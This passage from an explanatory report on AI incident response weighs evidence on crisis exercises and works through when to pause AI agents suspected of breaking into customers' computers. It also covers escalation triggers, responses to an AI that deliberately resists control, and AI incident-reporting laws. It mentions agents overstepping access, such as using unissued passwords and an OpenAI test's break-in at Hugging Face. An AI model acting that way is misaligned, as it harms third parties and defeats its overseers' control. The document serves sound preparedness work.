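### Do the exercises themselves work?

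It is hard to show that an exercise improves the response to a real emergency. *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security* (2019) reported no known systematic research on how after-action reviews affect preparedness for public health emergencies. It argued that the reviews could well help, citing evidence from other fields in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis and a survey of 67 fire crews. In the survey, crews that held more frequent reviews felt more strongly that their workplace took safety seriously. This finding is about attitudes rather than emergency response, and crews that already cared about safety may have held more reviews for that reason.

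Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, examined instead what successful teams do during an exercise. They studied 76 learners in 23 teams on the software platform that Vykopal and colleagues use. Teams had about 90 minutes to deal with a simulated cyber incident, with up to 18 tasks such as investigating a suspicious connection or writing a report.

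The researchers rated the kind of thinking each task called for and compared it with the most demanding thinking in the team's emails. For example, a task might call for a judgement about whether to inform the national cyber agency, while the team's only email said "Thanks for the info." Each step of mismatch, up to two, cut the odds of completing the task by about a third. One step would lower a 70 percent chance of completing a task to about 60 percent.

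However, mismatch explained very little of the difference between success and failure. A statistical model that used the wording of the emails and the platform's activity logs did much better. Given one completed task and one missed task, it would give the completed one a higher predicted chance of success about 80 percent of the time.

Borchers and colleagues predicted which teams would succeed, but didn't compare teams given different training. Understanding the incident may have helped some teams write better emails. The researchers also counted a missing email as the worst mismatch, so a team that ran out of time could look like one that failed because it communicated badly. The predictions might still help a facilitator spot a struggling team early, but they don't show that anyone learned from the exercise.

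A proper test would randomly assign teams to either a practice exercise or the same number of hours of reading, then put all of them through a new scenario. This would be a large but realistic project. Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021) ran 100 simulated emergencies with 347 staff at 22 Swedish primary care centres for a randomised trial of checklists, reported in *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*.

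### How sure should people be before they act?

An if-then plan for a crisis needs a trigger, and choosing one means deciding how many false alarms to accept. Suppose acting causes a loss of C whether or not the threat is real, while doing nothing causes a loss of L only if it is real. If the probability that the threat is real is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L, so acting has the lower expected loss when p is greater than C/L.

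Suppose an AI company learns at midnight that its AI agents may be breaking into customers' computers. The agents run on the company's own servers, so it can stop them by pausing the service. Each two-hour pause costs $10 million. If the attack is real and the agents keep running, they will do $20 million of damage in the next two hours, and the damage will double in every two-hour period after that. At each point, investigators expect to know within two hours whether the attack is real.

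| Time | Damage in the next two hours if the attack is real | Pause if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | $20 million | 50% |
| 2am | $40 million | 25% |
| 4am | $80 million | 12.5% |
| 6am | $160 million | 6.25% |

If the security team learns nothing new and puts the chance at 30 percent all night, pausing isn't worth it at midnight but is at 2am, because the damage at stake has doubled, which halves the chance needed to justify pausing. This drop can also end disagreements. A manager who thinks the chance is 20 percent and one who thinks it is 60 percent will disagree at midnight, but by 4am both should want to pause.

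The length of the investigation matters just as much. If the company knew at midnight that it would have no answer until 8am, it should compare the costs for the whole night. Pausing until then would cost $40 million, while leaving a real attack alone would cost $300 million, so pausing would be worthwhile if the chance of a real attack were above about 13 percent. At a 30 percent chance, waiting for certainty has an expected cost of $90 million, more than twice the cost of pausing all night. A team that keeps expecting an answer within two hours will tend to pause too late.

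The same rule can also favor holding back. A military response against a suspected state could do as much harm as the original attack. C/L would then be close to one, and the government would need to be almost certain before responding.

In a real decision, the damage won't double forever, the pause may not stop the agents, and nobody will know the probabilities exactly. But people only need to judge whether the probability is above the bar. The company can also do the arithmetic in advance and write down a rule, such as "If we can't rule out an attack by 2am, then the duty engineer pauses the service."

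Making a shutdown less costly also lowers the bar. If customers had a backup that cut the cost of each pause to $5 million, the midnight bar would fall from 50 to 25 percent. Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that officials will be readier to order a drastic shutdown if they know their country's food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it.

### What players ask for

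Players in AI exercises tend to ask for the same few preparations. Only escalation thresholds have much support from the experiments on checklists, debriefs and if-then plans, and that support is indirect. Contact lists have a little support, because a crisis checklist can include phone numbers. For the other preparations, past incidents show a need but not whether the preparations work.

| Preparation | Evidence so far | A direct test |
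|---|---|---|
| Escalation thresholds | If-then plans help individuals and small groups, probably a little | Give half of the groups a threshold and time their decisions |
| Contact lists | Some organisations in Cyber Storm had no process for contacting others | Call every number at 3am on a Sunday |
| Pre-delegated authority | Knight's staff had no rule for disconnecting a faulty system | Time a duty engineer halting a test system, with and without permission in advance |
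| Independent technical staff | Anthropic found a missed incident while gathering records for an outside evaluator | Give outside testers a developer's safety claims, some of them false |
| Backup communications | Emergency services in Manchester had no radio channel linking their control rooms | Switch off the main channel during a drill |

There is little need for a randomised trial of contact lists and backup communications. Calling a phone number shows whether it works. It is less certain that people will remember the backup exists, but a drill could check that.

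Independent technical staff are expensive and must work fast to be useful in a short crisis. In the AI company example, a team that takes until 8am to confirm the attack would not help with the decision to pause. It could still help the company decide when to restart, or the government decide whom to blame.

### Who may act, and on what signal

RAND found in 2025 that there was no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response, and that companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation.

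The difficulty comes partly from disagreement about what loss of control means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed existing definitions and proposed three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. They separate the first two by the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national.

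The distinction could stop officials from treating every misbehaving chatbot as a catastrophe. But it is hard to use as a trigger, because nobody knows in the first hour how much damage an incident will eventually do. A duty engineer needs a sign that is visible at the time, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it.

If the attack in the example were real, it would do about $8 million of damage in the hour the AI company spent finding an executive after midnight, which is nearly what a pause would cost. Authorizing the duty engineer in advance to pause the service would save that hour.

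However, permission to pause doesn't guarantee that the engineer will use it. On-call staff at OpenAI advised on 27 June that the test didn't need to stop, so a faster way to stop it would have made no difference that day. Fear of blame could also hold people back, as it did some of the emergency commanders whom Power and Alison interviewed. A company could promise in writing not to punish anyone for a pause made in good faith. It could also limit how long a pause lasts, for example to two hours, unless a manager renews it.

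Gruetzemacher, who also co-wrote the study of Intelligence Rising, would go further and let machines act on some triggers without waiting for a person. He distinguishes accidental loss of control from cases in which an AI deliberately resists. In an accident, several AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people can follow. For such accidents he proposes automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. Knight's $2 million limit could have worked this way if it had been connected.

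Gruetzemacher prefers to respond to an AI that resists with steps that people authorise one at a time. The first are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. Later steps include shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and the last resort is shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity. This order makes sense because mistakes do more harm with each step. But officials may not know at first whether they face an accident or an opponent, and Gruetzemacher largely leaves it to others to work out how they can tell. Pausing a single service is a reasonable start in either case.

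He also warns against lifting containment before removing the threat. OpenAI resumed its tests too early in July, which supports his warning. A plan should therefore list what people must check before a restart.

Stix and colleagues focus more on what an AI can do before anything goes wrong. They recommend giving each system only the tools and permissions its task requires. An agent without internet access can't attack another company directly, however long its managers take to respond. Restricting access may help more than a faster emergency meeting, but it can also make agents less useful, because much of their usefulness comes from their tools. They also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

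Even a good plan may fail if it starts late. RAND warns that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it, and that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not be enough. It also calls for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, which could help when an employee notices a problem managers would prefer to ignore.

### Reporting deadlines

Some laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of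 two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

All of these reporting deadlines are too long for a crisis that lasts hours. Damage that doubles every two hours would reach about 4,000 times its starting rate in a day if nothing stopped it. The deadlines are more useful for warning other companies and recording what goes wrong. A company that needs outside help has to ask for it long before the law requires a report.

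The laws also don't cover every incident that outsiders would want to know about. Stix and colleagues note that California's law counts loss of control as an incident that developers must report only when it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so that part of the law would not have required OpenAI to report it.
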